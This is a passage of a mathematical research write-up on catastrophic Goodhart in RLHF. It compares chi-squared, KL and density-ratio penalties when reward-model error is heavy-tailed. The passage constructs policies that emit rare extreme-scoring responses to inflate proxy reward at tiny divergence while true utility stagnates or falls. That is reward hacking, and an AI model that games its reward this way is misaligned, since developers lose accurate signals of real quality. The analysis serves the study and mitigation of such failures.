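The construction may look artificial because it needs a threshold far out in the tail. A more practical version only requires comparing responses. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a selector looks at n random values and returns the largest with a small probability, and otherwise returns one at random. They show that for values with a heavy Weibull tail, a KL-based measure of dependence stays bounded while the expected value of the selection grows without limit.

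A language model could do the same with its own responses, returning the best of n with probability ε and an ordinary response otherwise. The chi-squared divergence of this policy is about ε²n/2. With a Pareto reward, the best response has a reward on the order of n^(1/a), so ε must shrink like n^(−1/a) to keep the proxy gain fixed, and the divergence then scales like n^(1 − 2/a). The threshold is again a = 2, and below it the divergence falls toward zero as n grows. With a = 1.5 and n equal to one million, returning the best response once in about 2,700 times gives a proxy gain of 10 at a divergence of 0.07. With n equal to one billion, once in 268,000 times gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.007.

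A single policy can also have an infinite expected proxy reward. The limit from Kruse and colleagues is a/2 for chi-squared, so when the base policy has a = 1.5, a policy at finite divergence from it can have a power-law tail with any index above 0.75. This allows a Pareto distribution with index 0.9, which has an infinite mean. A policy that behaves like the base policy 99 percent of the time, and otherwise draws responses so that their scores follow this distribution, has a chi-squared divergence of only 0.00008.

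Training might not find such policies. If the base policy scores above a million once in a billion responses, ordinary sampling would rarely produce an example to reinforce. But training could reach them in stages, because each increase in the probability of high scores makes even higher scores easier to sample.

### Whole responses and single tokens

All of these figures are for distributions over whole responses. *Correlated Proxies* also treats RLHF this way in its theory, as a one-step problem in which the entire response is the action. With KL, it makes little difference whether the penalty is computed over the whole response or token by token, because the divergence of the whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Chi-squared doesn't add up this way, and summing it over tokens gives a much weaker penalty.

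Suppose a high-scoring response consists of 30 tokens, each of which the base policy would choose with probability one half. The base policy then writes it about once in a billion tries. If another policy always writes this response, its chi-squared divergence from the base policy is 1 at each token, for a total of 30. The chi-squared divergence measured on the whole response is about 1.07 billion. The KL divergence is 20.8 either way.

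This is enough to restore the counterexample at any tail index. If the new policy makes no token more than K times as likely as the base policy does, the chi-squared divergence at each token is at most a constant times the KL divergence there. For K = 1,000, the constant is about 169. In the last row of the table, the summed chi-squared would then be at most 0.08, compared with 230 million for whole responses. The sum would also go to zero as t grows, because KL does.

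The condition on K holds when extreme responses are rare because they contain many moderately unlikely tokens. It fails when they depend on a single token that the base policy almost never writes. The first case is realistic because a model with a fixed vocabulary can produce ever rarer responses by writing longer ones. A developer who wants the protection that chi-squared offers for a above 2 therefore has to compute chi-squared from the probability ratio of the complete response.

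### The boundary at a tail index of 2

At a = 2, the construction of Kwa and colleagues does not produce an arbitrarily large proxy gain at a fixed chi-squared divergence. As the threshold rises, the gain tends to 2c and the divergence to c², so the gain stays at about twice the square root of the divergence. At a divergence of 0.1, the gain is about 0.63.

The second moment of an exact Pareto reward with a = 2 is infinite, however, so some other family must do better. Putting all the extra weight above one threshold is inefficient here. A better policy spreads it over the whole range in proportion to the reward, up to a cutoff T. Let g equal U for scores up to T and zero beyond, and set

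w = 1 + ε(g − E[g])

for a small positive ε. Under the base policy E[g] is close to 2, and both E[g²] and E[gU] equal 2 log T. The chi-squared divergence is then about ε²(2 log T − 4), and the proxy gain is about ε(2 log T − 4). Eliminating ε gives

proxy gain ≈ √(chi-squared) · √(2 log T − 4).

For any fixed divergence, the gain grows without bound as T increases. This can happen even as the divergence goes to zero, for instance if ε shrinks like (log T)^(−3/4). A chi-squared penalty therefore fails, in the strict sense, to prevent catastrophic Goodhart at a = 2.

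When a = 2, the failure develops very slowly as the maximum score T grows. At a chi-squared divergence of 0.1, the proxy gain is about 1.5 when T is a million. A gain of 10 requires log T of about 502, or T near 10^218, and no reward model produces scores that large. When a = 1.5, the same kind of policy reaches a gain of 10 at the same divergence with T of only about 114,000. The order-q boundary at a = q' behaves like the a = 2 case, and the gain at a fixed divergence grows like (log T)^(1/q').

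Although the theoretical cutoff at a = 2 is sharp, the severity of the failure changes gradually around it. Just below 2, the exponent a − 2 is close to zero, so the chi-squared penalty falls very slowly as the threshold rises. At a = 1.9, reducing the penalty by a factor of ten requires a threshold ten billion times higher.

### Why the true gain vanishes

For the failing cases to count as catastrophic Goodhart, the true gain must go to zero. Corollary 1 already implies this when V is light-tailed, because these policies have a vanishing KL divergence as well. A direct argument from chi-squared needs much less. Since the true gain is the covariance of w and V, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

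|true gain| ≤ σ_V · √(chi-squared),

where σ_V is the standard deviation of V under the base policy. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same inequality in its proofs, but applies it to the standardized proxy and to a combination of proxy and true reward, both of which need a proxy with finite variance. Applied to V alone, it also covers a proxy whose variance is infinite.

The bound holds for any dependence between error and utility. In the a = 1.5 example with threshold t = 10⁶, the proxy gain is 10 and the true gain is at most 0.105 standard deviations of V. Raising t to 10¹² lowers the bound to 0.0033 standard deviations and leaves the proxy gain at 10. For the policy with infinite expected proxy reward, the bound is 0.009 standard deviations.

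The bound limits the size of the change in either direction, so it also rules out large losses. Even if the highest-scoring responses are as harmful as V allows, a policy with a small chi-squared divergence produces them too rarely to lower expected V much.

The bound does not establish that training must end at such a policy. A policy could use nearly all of its allowed chi-squared divergence to improve responses and a vanishing remainder to reach extreme scores, and its proxy reward would still be unbounded. Kwa and colleagues likewise describe their policies under KL as one family of high performers among others, and they expect the outcome to depend on how training proceeds.

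They argue informally that a capped KL divergence would probably leave true utility near the base level. In their toy model, an AI can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how extreme those errors are. Once the errors are extreme enough, lowering quality reduces proxy reward less than exploiting errors less often does.

The argument carries over to chi-squared when a is below 2. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the error, and a policy divides a small budget D between raising quality and raising the probability of scores above t. Using d of the budget on quality raises the proxy by up to √d. With a = 1.5 and t at one million, using d on extreme scores raises it by about 95√d. The split that maximizes total proxy gain therefore uses only about 1/9,000 of the budget on quality. The true gain is about 1 percent of what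 it would be if the whole budget went to quality, and it falls to zero as t rises.

Kwa and colleagues consider a variant of the objective in which the developer maximizes a bounded function of expected reward, such as a sigmoid, minus the KL penalty. All near-optimal policies then have almost no true gain, because once the bounded function is close to its maximum, the only way to improve is to shrink the divergence. The same is true with chi-squared in place of KL when a is below 2. If a policy comes within η of the best possible value, its chi-squared divergence is at most η/β, and its true gain is at most σ_V√(η/β). Applying the sigmoid to each response's reward before averaging would avoid the problem, because each reward would then be bounded.

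### When true utility is heavy-tailed too

For a divergence of order q, Hölder's inequality takes the place of Cauchy–Schwarz:

|true gain| ≤ (E[|w − 1|^q])^(1/q) · (E[|V − E[V]|^q'])^(1/q').

The first factor goes to zero as the divergence does, so the true gain vanishes whenever V has a finite moment of order q'. For chi-squared this means a finite variance, and for order 1.5 it means a finite third absolute moment. The penalty fails when the upper tail of the proxy U lacks this finite moment, so the argument covers a heavy-tailed error added to a utility that has it.

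If V has no finite second moment, a small chi-squared divergence no longer limits the true gain, and the result depends on whether the highest scores come from true utility or from error. Suppose V and X are independent and both have Pareto tails with a = 1.5 and the same scale. A very high score then comes from true utility half the time. About half of the threshold policies' proxy gain is therefore true gain, so a proxy gain of 10 brings a true gain of about 5 even as the chi-squared divergence approaches zero. Optimizing the proxy without limit would then increase true utility without limit.

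If V has a slightly lighter tail, with an index of 1.8, its variance is still infinite and the bound is still uninformative. But the share of high scores that come from V shrinks as the threshold rises, and the true gain of the threshold policies falls to zero like t^(−0.3). This time, the conclusion depends on independence.

Dependence between the error and true utility can also cause real harm. If every outcome above some score has V = −U and X = 2U, each unit of proxy gain from those outcomes lowers true utility by one unit. With a = 1.5, the threshold policies' true losses grow without bound as their chi-squared divergence goes to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound rules this out when V has finite variance, but here V has the same heavy tail as the error, so its variance is infinite.

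## When chi-squared regularization guarantees a positive true gain

If the error has a tail index above 2 and true utility has finite variance, the proxy also has finite variance, and a chi-squared penalty has an optimum. Whether true utility improves at that optimum depends on how the proxy and true utility vary together under the base policy.

### The true gain as a covariance

The penalty here is β/2 times chi-squared, which is β times the order-2 alpha-divergence. As long as the optimal policy gives every outcome some weight, its density ratio is a straight line in the score:

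w = 1 + (U − E[U])/β.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the same solution for each prompt, with negative weights set to zero. Because the proxy gain and the true gain are the covariances of w with U and V, substituting the straight line gives

proxy gain = Var(U)/β and true gain = Cov(U, V)/β.

The chi-squared divergence is Var(U)/β². The formulas are exact when β is at least the gap between the mean score and the lowest possible score. If scores have no lower limit, the policy always gives some outcomes zero probability, but this makes little difference when β is large compared with the spread of the scores.

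Under a strong enough penalty, the true gain is positive exactly when U and V are positively correlated under the base policy. The shape of the error's tail doesn't otherwise affect the sign of the true gain. Halving β doubles both gains, until the weight on the lowest scores reaches zero.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves the corresponding formula for KL, where the gain in any reward is its covariance with the exponential weight, and uses it to predict the results of training from samples of the base model alone. The KL estimator needs exp(U/β) to have a finite mean, which it does not have for a Pareto reward. The chi-squared version needs only an ordinary covariance and variance. If V is bounded, the sample covariance has a finite standard error for any a above 2, but the sample variance of U has one only if a is above 4. A developer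 who can measure V on a sample of responses could therefore predict the true gain more reliably than the proxy gain.

### How much of the proxy gain is real

Dividing the two gains gives the share of the proxy gain that is real, Cov(U, V)/Var(U). If the error is independent of V, this is

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

A Pareto error with a minimum of 1 has variance a/((a − 1)²(a − 2)), which goes to infinity as a approaches 2 from above. The real share therefore goes to zero, and is roughly (a − 2)/2 when Var(V) = 1 and a is close to 2.

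Suppose half of the base policy's answers are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = −1), and each score includes an independent Pareto error with tail index a. With β = 2, every answer keeps a positive weight if a is above 2.

| Tail index a | Variance of error | Correlation of U and V | Real share of proxy gain | Chi-squared at β = 2 | True gain at chi-squared 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 82% | 0.31 | 0.29 |
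| 3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 57% | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.56 | 31% | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 2.2 | 7.6 | 0.34 | 12% | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| 2.1 | 17 | 0.23 | 5.4% | 4.6 | 0.07 |
| 2.01 | 197 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 50 | 0.02 |

At β = 2 the true gain is 0.5 in every row, so good answers rise from 50 to 75 percent regardless of the tail index. A heavier tail increases both the proxy gain and the divergence, but the added proxy gain is all error. If the divergence is capped, a heavier tail means more of it goes toward error, so the true gain shrinks. The true gain equals r·σ_V·√(chi-squared), where r is the correlation between U and V and σ_V is the standard deviation of V. No policy can gain more than σ_V·√(chi-squared), so r is the fraction of this upper bound that the proxy delivers.

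The formula for the real share requires the error to be uncorrelated with V, which is a weaker condition than independence. Kwa and colleagues remark that independence seems not to hold in practice, and they give an example in which V is standard normal and the error is zero unless V lies between −1 and 1. Within that range, the error is normal with variance 4. If a policy keeps only outcomes that score above a threshold, then as the threshold rises, more of those outcomes have V just below 1, and expected V approaches 1. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it is 1 because a higher V within that range makes a very high score more likely. With an independent normal error, expected V would rise without limit. The error in the example is still uncorrelated with V, so under a strong chi-squared penalty about 27 percent of the proxy gain is real.

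If error and utility are correlated, the real share becomes

(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2Cov(V, X)).

The same ratio appears in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). When V and X are jointly normal, it is the average share of a high score threshold that V contributes. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V has a larger variance than the error, and find that a negative covariance between the two then helps. Differentiating the ratio shows that the effect reverses when the error has the larger variance, as a Pareto error usually will when a is close to 2. With Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 3 and a covariance of −1.2, the share is −12.5 percent and the proxy is negatively correlated with V, so optimizing the proxy lowers true utility.

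### A lower bound for any policy

These formulas describe one family of policies. Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies* covers any policy that never produces an outcome the base policy cannot produce. Let G be the proxy gain divided by σ_U, the standard deviation of U under the base policy. If the correlation r is positive, then

true gain / σ_V ≥ (G − √(1 − r²) · √(chi-squared)) / r.

To prove this, standardize U and V so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The standardized proxy splits into r times the standardized V, plus a remainder e. The remainder has mean zero and is uncorrelated with V, and its variance is 1 − r² because the two parts' variances must add up to 1. Averaging over the new policy gives

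G = r · (true gain / σ_V) + E[(w − 1)e].

The last term is at most √(1 − r²) · √(chi-squared) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Moving it to the other side and dividing by r gives the theorem.

The bound has a simple reading when the error is uncorrelated with V. In that case σ_U·√(1 − r²) is the standard deviation of the error, σ_X, and the theorem becomes

true gain ≥ proxy gain − σ_X · √(chi-squared).

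The subtracted term is the most that error could contribute to the proxy gain at that divergence. Huang and colleagues use a similar inequality, with the reward model's mean squared error in place of a correlation, to limit how far a chi-squared-regularized policy falls short of a chosen comparison policy. They also prove that no method with access to the same reward model can improve on their guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They assume bounded rewards. With an unbounded Pareto error, their approach also requires a above 2, because otherwise the mean squared error is infinite.

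### How loose the bound is

For the straight-line policy, G equals √(chi-squared), and the bound becomes

true gain / σ_V ≥ (1 − √(1 − r²))/r · √(chi-squared).

At r = 0.5 the bound is 0.27·σ_V·√(chi-squared), while the straight-line policy's exact true gain is 0.5·σ_V·√(chi-squared), almost twice as much. At r = 0.9 the coefficients are 0.63 and 0.9, and for small r the bound approaches half the exact gain. *Correlated Proxies* shows that no policy can make the bound larger than this at a given divergence. The bound is loose because the Cauchy–Schwarz step allows for a policy whose divergence is entirely along the remainder e, whereas a fraction r² of the straight-line policy's divergence is along V.

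A tighter bound comes from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, who look for the worst true utility that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their result is

true gain / σ_V ≥ rG − √(1 − r²) · √(chi-squared − G²).

The bound follows from splitting V into a part proportional to U and a part uncorrelated with U, rather than splitting U in the same way along V. The part of w − 1 proportional to the standardized proxy has mean square G², so only the remainder, with mean square chi-squared minus G², can lower the expected value of V. For the straight-line policy, this remainder is zero and the bound equals the exact gain.

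Squaring and rearranging shows that both bounds guarantee a positive true gain exactly when G exceeds √(1 − r²)·√(chi-squared). The newer bound guarantees a larger gain, but only for the same policies.

### The square-root objective

*Correlated Proxies* turns the theorem into a training objective by dropping the constants:

maximize E[U] under the new policy, minus σ_U·√(1 − r²) · √(chi-squared).

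The penalty is the square root of chi-squared, and the correlation determines its coefficient. If the policy can reweight outcomes in any way, the best policy under this objective has a strictly positive true gain for any a above 2 and any r between 0 and 1.

At the base policy, the net value (proxy gain minus penalty) is zero. A small distance along the straight-line policies, the proxy gain is σ_U·√(chi-squared), so the net value is σ_U·√(chi-squared)·(1 − √(1 − r²)), which is positive. If scores have no lower limit, replacing very low scores with a sufficiently low floor when computing the weights gives a policy that works nearly as well. A policy that maximizes net value exists because U has finite variance, which makes the penalty outgrow the proxy gain at large divergences. The maximum net value must also be positive, so by Theorem 5.1 the maximizing policy has a positive true gain.

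For an exact Pareto proxy with a = 3 and a correlation of 0.5 with V, the best policy drops all outcomes that score below about 1.7, which leaves the top 21 percent. The policy's chi-squared divergence is about 18, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.83 standard deviations of V.

A developer has to estimate r, and Liu and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to choose it when the true reward is unknown. The guarantee still holds if the estimate is too low, but is lost if it is too high. A low estimate makes the coefficient larger than necessary, and any policy with a positive net value at that larger coefficient also has one at the correct coefficient.

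### When the policy cannot choose every reweighting

The assumption that a policy can attain every reweighting fails for language models because users choose the prompts. A policy can change how often it gives each response to a prompt, but not how often the prompt arrives. *Correlated Proxies* states that improvement is hard to guarantee in general decision processes. For every r between 0 and 1, its Theorem A.3 gives a counterexample in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, yet no policy raises the lower bound above zero.

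At r = 0.5, the counterexample amounts to two prompts. The first appears two-thirds of the time, and the base policy answers it well (U = 1, V = 1) or badly (U = 0, V = −1) with equal probability. The second has only one possible answer, with U = −1 and V = 0. Always answering the first prompt well would raise the proxy by 0.33 and true utility by 0.67, but the square-root penalty would be 0.58. Smaller changes reduce the proxy gain and the penalty in proportion, so the base policy is the best policy under the objective. An ordinary chi-squared penalty with β = 1 does better, raising good answers to the first prompt from 50 to 75 percent. That penalty is flat near the base policy, so even a weak incentive moves the policy a little, whereas the square-root penalty grows linearly from the start.

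Training with the ordinary penalty can also lower expected true utility where the square-root objective does not. When training reweights responses separately for each prompt, the true gain is the average covariance of U and V within prompts, divided by β. Differences between prompts contribute to the overall correlation but not to this average. Suppose two prompts are equally common and each has two equally likely responses. The responses have (U, V) values of (2, 1) and (1, 2) for the first prompt, and (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) for the second. The overall correlation is 0.8, but within each prompt the higher-scoring response has lower true utility. With β = 1, training with the ordinary penalty lowers expected true utility by 0.25.

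The square-root objective again stays at the base policy. Since the base policy has a net value of zero, the best policy's net value cannot be negative, so the theorem rules out a true loss. The useful check before training a language model with an ordinary chi-squared penalty is therefore the covariance within prompts.

In tasks with many steps, the theorem treats each state-action pair as an outcome, and chi-squared compares how often the two policies reach each pair. *Correlated Proxies* proves that penalizing only the difference in action probabilities cannot give a comparable guarantee with any f-divergence, because small changes in action can lead to very different states. Developers usually have to estimate the divergence over states with a neural network. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained this way still sometimes reached states and actions that the base policy never did,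 where the theorem does not apply.

### Where correlation stops being informative

When a is 2 or less, the variance of U is infinite and the correlation is undefined. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) excludes such errors from its analysis of correlation for this reason. A developer might not notice the problem, because any finite sample has a sample correlation. If V has a finite variance and a positive covariance with U, the sample correlation will tend to be positive and to shrink as the sample grows, since ever larger scores inflate the sample variance of U. When a = 1.5, a sample a million times larger reduces the correlation only about tenfold. A sizable correlation in a few thousand responses is therefore weak evidence that the variance is finite.

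Even with a finite variance, the guarantee disappears at large divergences. Once a policy uses only scores above a high threshold τ, its expected proxy reward grows in proportion to τ, and its chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to τ^a. The attainable proxy gain therefore grows as the divergence to the power 1/a, while the subtracted term grows faster, as the square root of the divergence. For the Pareto proxy with a = 3 and r = 0.5, the lower bound peaks at the divergence of 18 given above and reaches zero at about 76, when the policy uses only the top 5 percent of scores. At a divergence of 1,000, Theorem 5.1 would allow a loss of about 15 standard deviations of V.

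This does not necessarily mean that V falls. In the worst case that Liu and colleagues construct, V rises with the score up to the policy's threshold and falls beyond it. A positive correlation cannot rule out that case, because it mostly reflects the ordinary outcomes that make up most of the base policy's output.

Suppose the base policy gives good answers 50 percent of the time (U = V = 1) and poor answers 49.9 percent of the time (U = V = −1). The remaining 0.1 percent are harmful answers that the reward model badly overrates, with V = −5 and U = 10. The correlation between U and V is 0.89, although the highest-scoring answers are the worst. With β = 2, a chi-squared penalty still raises expected true utility by 0.47. Harmful answers become six times as common but make up only 0.6 percent of the total, and the shift from poor to good answers affects expected utility far more. A policy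 that gave only the highest-scoring answers would have a true utility of −5.

With a Pareto error, a chi-squared penalty can raise expected true utility even when keeping only the highest-scoring outcomes would lower it. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a true utility V that is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and a Pareto error that tends to be large when V is small. The proxy reward U is the sum of the two. If the error has a minimum of 1 and a tail index of a = 3, its covariance with V is −0.3, and the correlation between U and V is 0.65. A chi-squared penalty with β = 1.5 then raises expected V from 1 to 1.47, while keeping only outcomes with U above 100 lowers it to about one millionth, close to the minimum of zero.

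Selecting outcomes above an ever higher proxy score can eventually drive expected true utility to minus infinity, even when the proxy is almost perfectly correlated with true utility V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every value of V, but a heavier tail where V is lower. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of V's, the correlation is 0.995, and about 99 percent of the proxy gain under a strong chi-squared penalty is a gain in true utility.

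## How true gain falls again as the penalty is loosened

Weakening the chi-squared penalty can eventually reduce the true gain even when the error is independent of V, unlike in the last example. If the error has a Pareto tail with index a above 2 and V has a much lighter tail, the true gain rises to a peak as β falls and then returns to zero, while expected proxy reward grows without limit.

### Keeping only the highest scores

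The first case is a policy that samples from the base policy and keeps only outcomes with U above a threshold t. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues gives conditions under which this policy's expected V returns to its base value as t goes to infinity. V must have a finite mean and be independent of the error X. X must be subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent copies of X exceeds a very large value about twice as often as one copy does. This happens when large sums come from one large term, as they do for power-law and lognormal variables. Finally, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) must go to zero for some p above 1. If V also has a power-law tail, its index must therefore exceed a by more than 1.

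The proof compares the distribution of V before and after selection. An outcome with V = v passes the threshold if X exceeds t − v, so selection multiplies the probability of v by something proportional to

Q(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

If Q were 1 everywhere, selection would leave V unchanged. Kwa and colleagues split the values of V into four regions, using a boundary h that goes to infinity much more slowly than t, and show that no region shifts the average of V in the limit.

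| Value of V | Why the average of V does not shift |
|---|---|
| Below −h | Such values are rare, and selection makes them rarer |
| From −h to h | The tail of X is so flat near t that Q is almost exactly 1 |
| From h to t − h | V and X would both have to be fairly large, which is much less likely than one very large X |
| Above t − h | V would have to reach almost t by itself, and its tail is too light |

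For a Pareto error with a = 3 and t = 10,000, we can take h = 100. Between −100 and 100, Q stays between 0.97 and 1.03. For the third region, two independent errors both exceed 5,000 with probability 6 × 10⁻²³, while a single error exceeds 10,000 with probability 10⁻¹². V has a lighter tail than the error, so V and X are even less likely to both be moderately large.

The theorem concerns a hard threshold, but it extends to chi-squared. The optimal chi-squared weight is proportional to (U − t)₊, where t is now the score below which the policy gives outcomes zero probability. This weight is the integral, over all r above t, of a function that equals 1 when U exceeds r and 0 otherwise. The chi-squared policy is therefore a mixture of hard-threshold policies with thresholds of t or higher, and its expected V is a weighted average of theirs. As β goes to zero, t goes to infinity, so the expected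 V of these policies and of their mixture approaches its value under the base policy. The same argument covers any order q above 1 for which an optimum exists.

### How fast the gain disappears

The second region of the proof also gives the rate. For a Pareto error, Q(v) is (1 − v/t)^(−a), which is about 1 + av/t when t is large. Weighting V by this factor raises its mean by

a · Var(V) / t.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use direct integration for the special case where V is uniform between 0 and 1. If we convert their density exponent to a tail index, their expected V above the threshold is 1/2 + a/(12t). This V has variance 1/12, so their result agrees with the general one.

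Under chi-squared, the average weight on outcomes with V = v is proportional to the mean of (X − (t − v))₊, which is (t − v)^(1 − a)/(a − 1). The exponent is a − 1 instead of a, so the true gain is about (a − 1) · Var(V)/t. For an alpha-divergence of order q, the weight is a power s = 1/(q − 1) of the excess over t, and the same calculation gives

true gain ≈ (a − s) · Var(V) / t.

The chi-squared coefficient is smaller because chi-squared gives more weight to higher scores, and among outcomes above the threshold, those with higher V tend to have lower scores. An outcome with V = v needs an error above t − v to pass the threshold t, and a Pareto error that large exceeds t − v by (t − v)/(a − 1) on average. This excess is smaller when v is higher. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between score and true utility becomes negative among the highest scores when V is uniform and the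 error has a power-law tail.

For chi-squared, the threshold is related to the divergence by

1 + chi-squared ≈ (2(a − 1)/(a − 2)) · t^a.

The true gain therefore falls like the chi-squared divergence to the power −1/a. With a = 3, an eightfold increase in divergence halves the gain. As the penalty coefficient β shrinks, the gain falls like β^(1/(a − 1)), so with a = 3 a hundredfold cut in β reduces the gain tenfold. For any order q with an optimum, the gain falls like exp(−D/a), where D is the Rényi divergence of that order. Changing the order changes the constant factor but not this exponent.

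Under the chi-squared penalty, expected proxy reward is about at/(a − 2), so it grows in proportion to t. The true gain shrinks in proportion to 1/t, which means that each doubling of the proxy reward eventually halves the true gain.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, half of the base policy's answers are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = −1), and each score includes an independent Pareto error with a minimum of 1 and a = 3. The penalty is again β/2 times chi-squared, so the weight is w = (U − t)₊/β. Since w must have a mean of 1, β must equal the mean of (U − t)₊.

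Let A be the mean of (U − t)₊ among good answers and B its mean among bad answers. The policy produces good and bad answers in the ratio A to B, and since V averages zero under the base policy, the true gain is (A − B)/(A + B). Good answers score at least 2 and bad answers at least 0. For t between 0 and 2, every good answer therefore stays, and

A = 5/2 − t and B = 1/(2(t + 1)²).

Above t = 2, A becomes 1/(2(t − 1)²), and the true gain simplifies to 2t/(t² + 1).

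| Threshold t | β | Chi-squared | Mean proxy reward | True gain | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.44 | 2.4 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 2.7 | 0.67 | 83% |
| 4/3 | 0.63 | 2.2 | 3.35 | 0.854 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.023 | 410 | 14 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.0052 | 3,800 | 29.6 | 0.198 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 4 million | 300 | 0.020 | 51% |

While the penalty is strong enough that every answer keeps some weight, the gain follows the covariance formula, which here is 1/β. The gain peaks at t = 4/3, where the policy has dropped 92 percent of the bad answers and none of the good ones. Beyond that point, the policy gives more and more weight to the remaining bad answers, which have unusually large errors. Above t = 2, it also drops good answers whose errors are too small. At t = 10, a good answer keeps some weight only if its error exceeds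 9, and a bad one only if its error exceeds 11, so being good makes little difference to whether an answer is kept.

The peak in true gain is not visible in the proxy reward, which rises from 3.35 to 29.6 while the share of good answers falls from 93 to 60 percent. A policy trained with β = 5, which has a chi-squared divergence of only 0.07, would have about the same true gain as the policy at t = 10.

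A developer who can measure V on samples from the base policy could find the peak before training by computing w for each sampled answer at several values of β and averaging w·V. N reweighted samples carry roughly as much information as N/(1 + chi-squared) ordinary samples. At the peak, that is about 31 percent of N, so a few thousand labelled answers would be enough. At t = 10, it is about one in 3,800, and the estimate would depend on a handful of answers.

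Heavier tails lower the peak gain but don't remove it. For a tail index a, the best threshold in this example is 2(a − 1)/a. At that threshold, good answers outnumber bad ones by (3 − 2/a)^a to 1. With a = 2.1, the peak gain is 0.64, but reaching it takes a chi-squared divergence of about 14.

### The contrast with KL

Under the chi-squared penalty, each β in the table has one optimal policy, with a finite proxy reward and a positive true gain. For the same scores, a KL budget does not limit proxy reward, however small the budget is. The policy at t = 10 has a KL divergence of about 7.5 from the base policy and a mean proxy reward of 29.6. Other policies with the same KL divergence, or even a hundredth of it, have mean proxy rewards above a million.

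With a KL penalty, the objective also leaves the true gain undetermined at every β. Adding a tiny probability of extreme scores raises the objective without limit, whether the rest of the policy gives only good answers or matches the base policy. With a chi-squared penalty and a above 2, the true gain disappears only as β approaches zero, so the developer can avoid this by keeping β high enough.

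### Capping the density ratio

Under a cap of C on the density ratio, the optimal policy keeps the top 1/C of outcomes, which is the hard-threshold selection of Theorem 5. Loosening the cap raises the threshold, so the true gain again falls back toward zero. For a Pareto error, the threshold is about C^(1/a) and the gain is about a · Var(V)/C^(1/a).

In the coin example, the best cap is 1.93, which keeps the top 52 percent of answers. It keeps every good answer and drops 96 percent of the bad ones, for a true gain of 0.929, compared with 0.854 at the chi-squared peak. The best cap can never do worse than the best chi-squared penalty, because the chi-squared policy is a mixture of hard-threshold policies and cannot have a higher true gain than the best of them. This holds for every alpha-divergence of order above 1 and for any dependence between V and the error.

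A cap also works for tail indices between 1 and 2, where the chi-squared penalty has no optimum. With a tail index of a = 1.5, a cap of 1.68 raises the share of good answers in the example from 50 to 84 percent.

Far beyond the peak, how the penalties compare depends on what the developer holds fixed. For a = 3 and large t, the true gain multiplied by the mean proxy reward approaches 4.5 · Var(V) under a cap, 6 · Var(V) under chi-squared and 12 · Var(V) under a divergence of order 1.6. At the same high proxy reward, lower orders keep more of the true gain because the proxy reward comes from a few enormous scores, so the threshold can stay lower for everything else.

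Best-of-n sampling, which caps w at n, shows the same rise and fall. Kwa and colleagues simulated it with independent V and X for n from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials at each value. V was either normal or Student t with 10 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 2. The error had a standard deviation of 1, except when it was Lévy-distributed. With normal errors, V rose throughout. Lognormal errors and Student t errors with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom made six combinations with the two kinds of V. In five of these, V rose at first and began to decline at an n of around 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, with 5 degrees of freedom for the error and 10 for V, V peaked only near the largest n. With Lévy errors, whose tail index of 0.5 makes even their mean infinite, V never rose significantly above zero.

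El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case with a much smaller error, 1/256 of V's standard deviation, and a tail index of 2.5. As the threshold rises, expected V climbs almost to its maximum, then drops sharply back to its original mean. They suggest that in such cases it may be safer to stop selecting once the fraction kept is about equal to the ratio of the error's standard deviation to V's. Under that rule, a developer whose proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with V would keep the top 14 percent and no fewer. The rule is too cautious in the coin example, where it would keep the top 87 percent but the best threshold keeps 52 percent. The developer also has to know the size of the error to apply it.

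### True utility with a power-law tail

So far we have assumed that V has a light tail. If V and the error are independent and both have power-law tails, the outcome depends on the difference d between V's tail index and the error's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate the expected V above a threshold for indices above 2. For chi-squared, the same calculation with the weight (U − t)₊ gives the same powers of t.

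| V's tail index minus the error's (d) | True gain as t grows |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | Grows in proportion to t |
| Between 0 and 1 | Grows like t^(1 − d) |
| Between 1 and 2 | Falls like t^(1 − d) |
| Above 2 | Falls like 1/t |

When V has a tail index of 3.5 and the error has a tail index of 3, most of the highest scores come from error. The few that come from V are so valuable that the true gain still grows like √t, although it makes up a shrinking share of the proxy gain. Theorem 5 therefore requires V's tail to be lighter by more than a factor of t, because unlimited optimization can still increase V when its tail is only somewhat lighter than the error's.

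Among the highest scores, the correlation between score and V is positive when d is below 1, which fits the growth in the table. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that this correlation is negative whenever d is between 0 and 2, but the constant they describe as positive in their formula is negative when d is below 1.

### When the error depends on true utility

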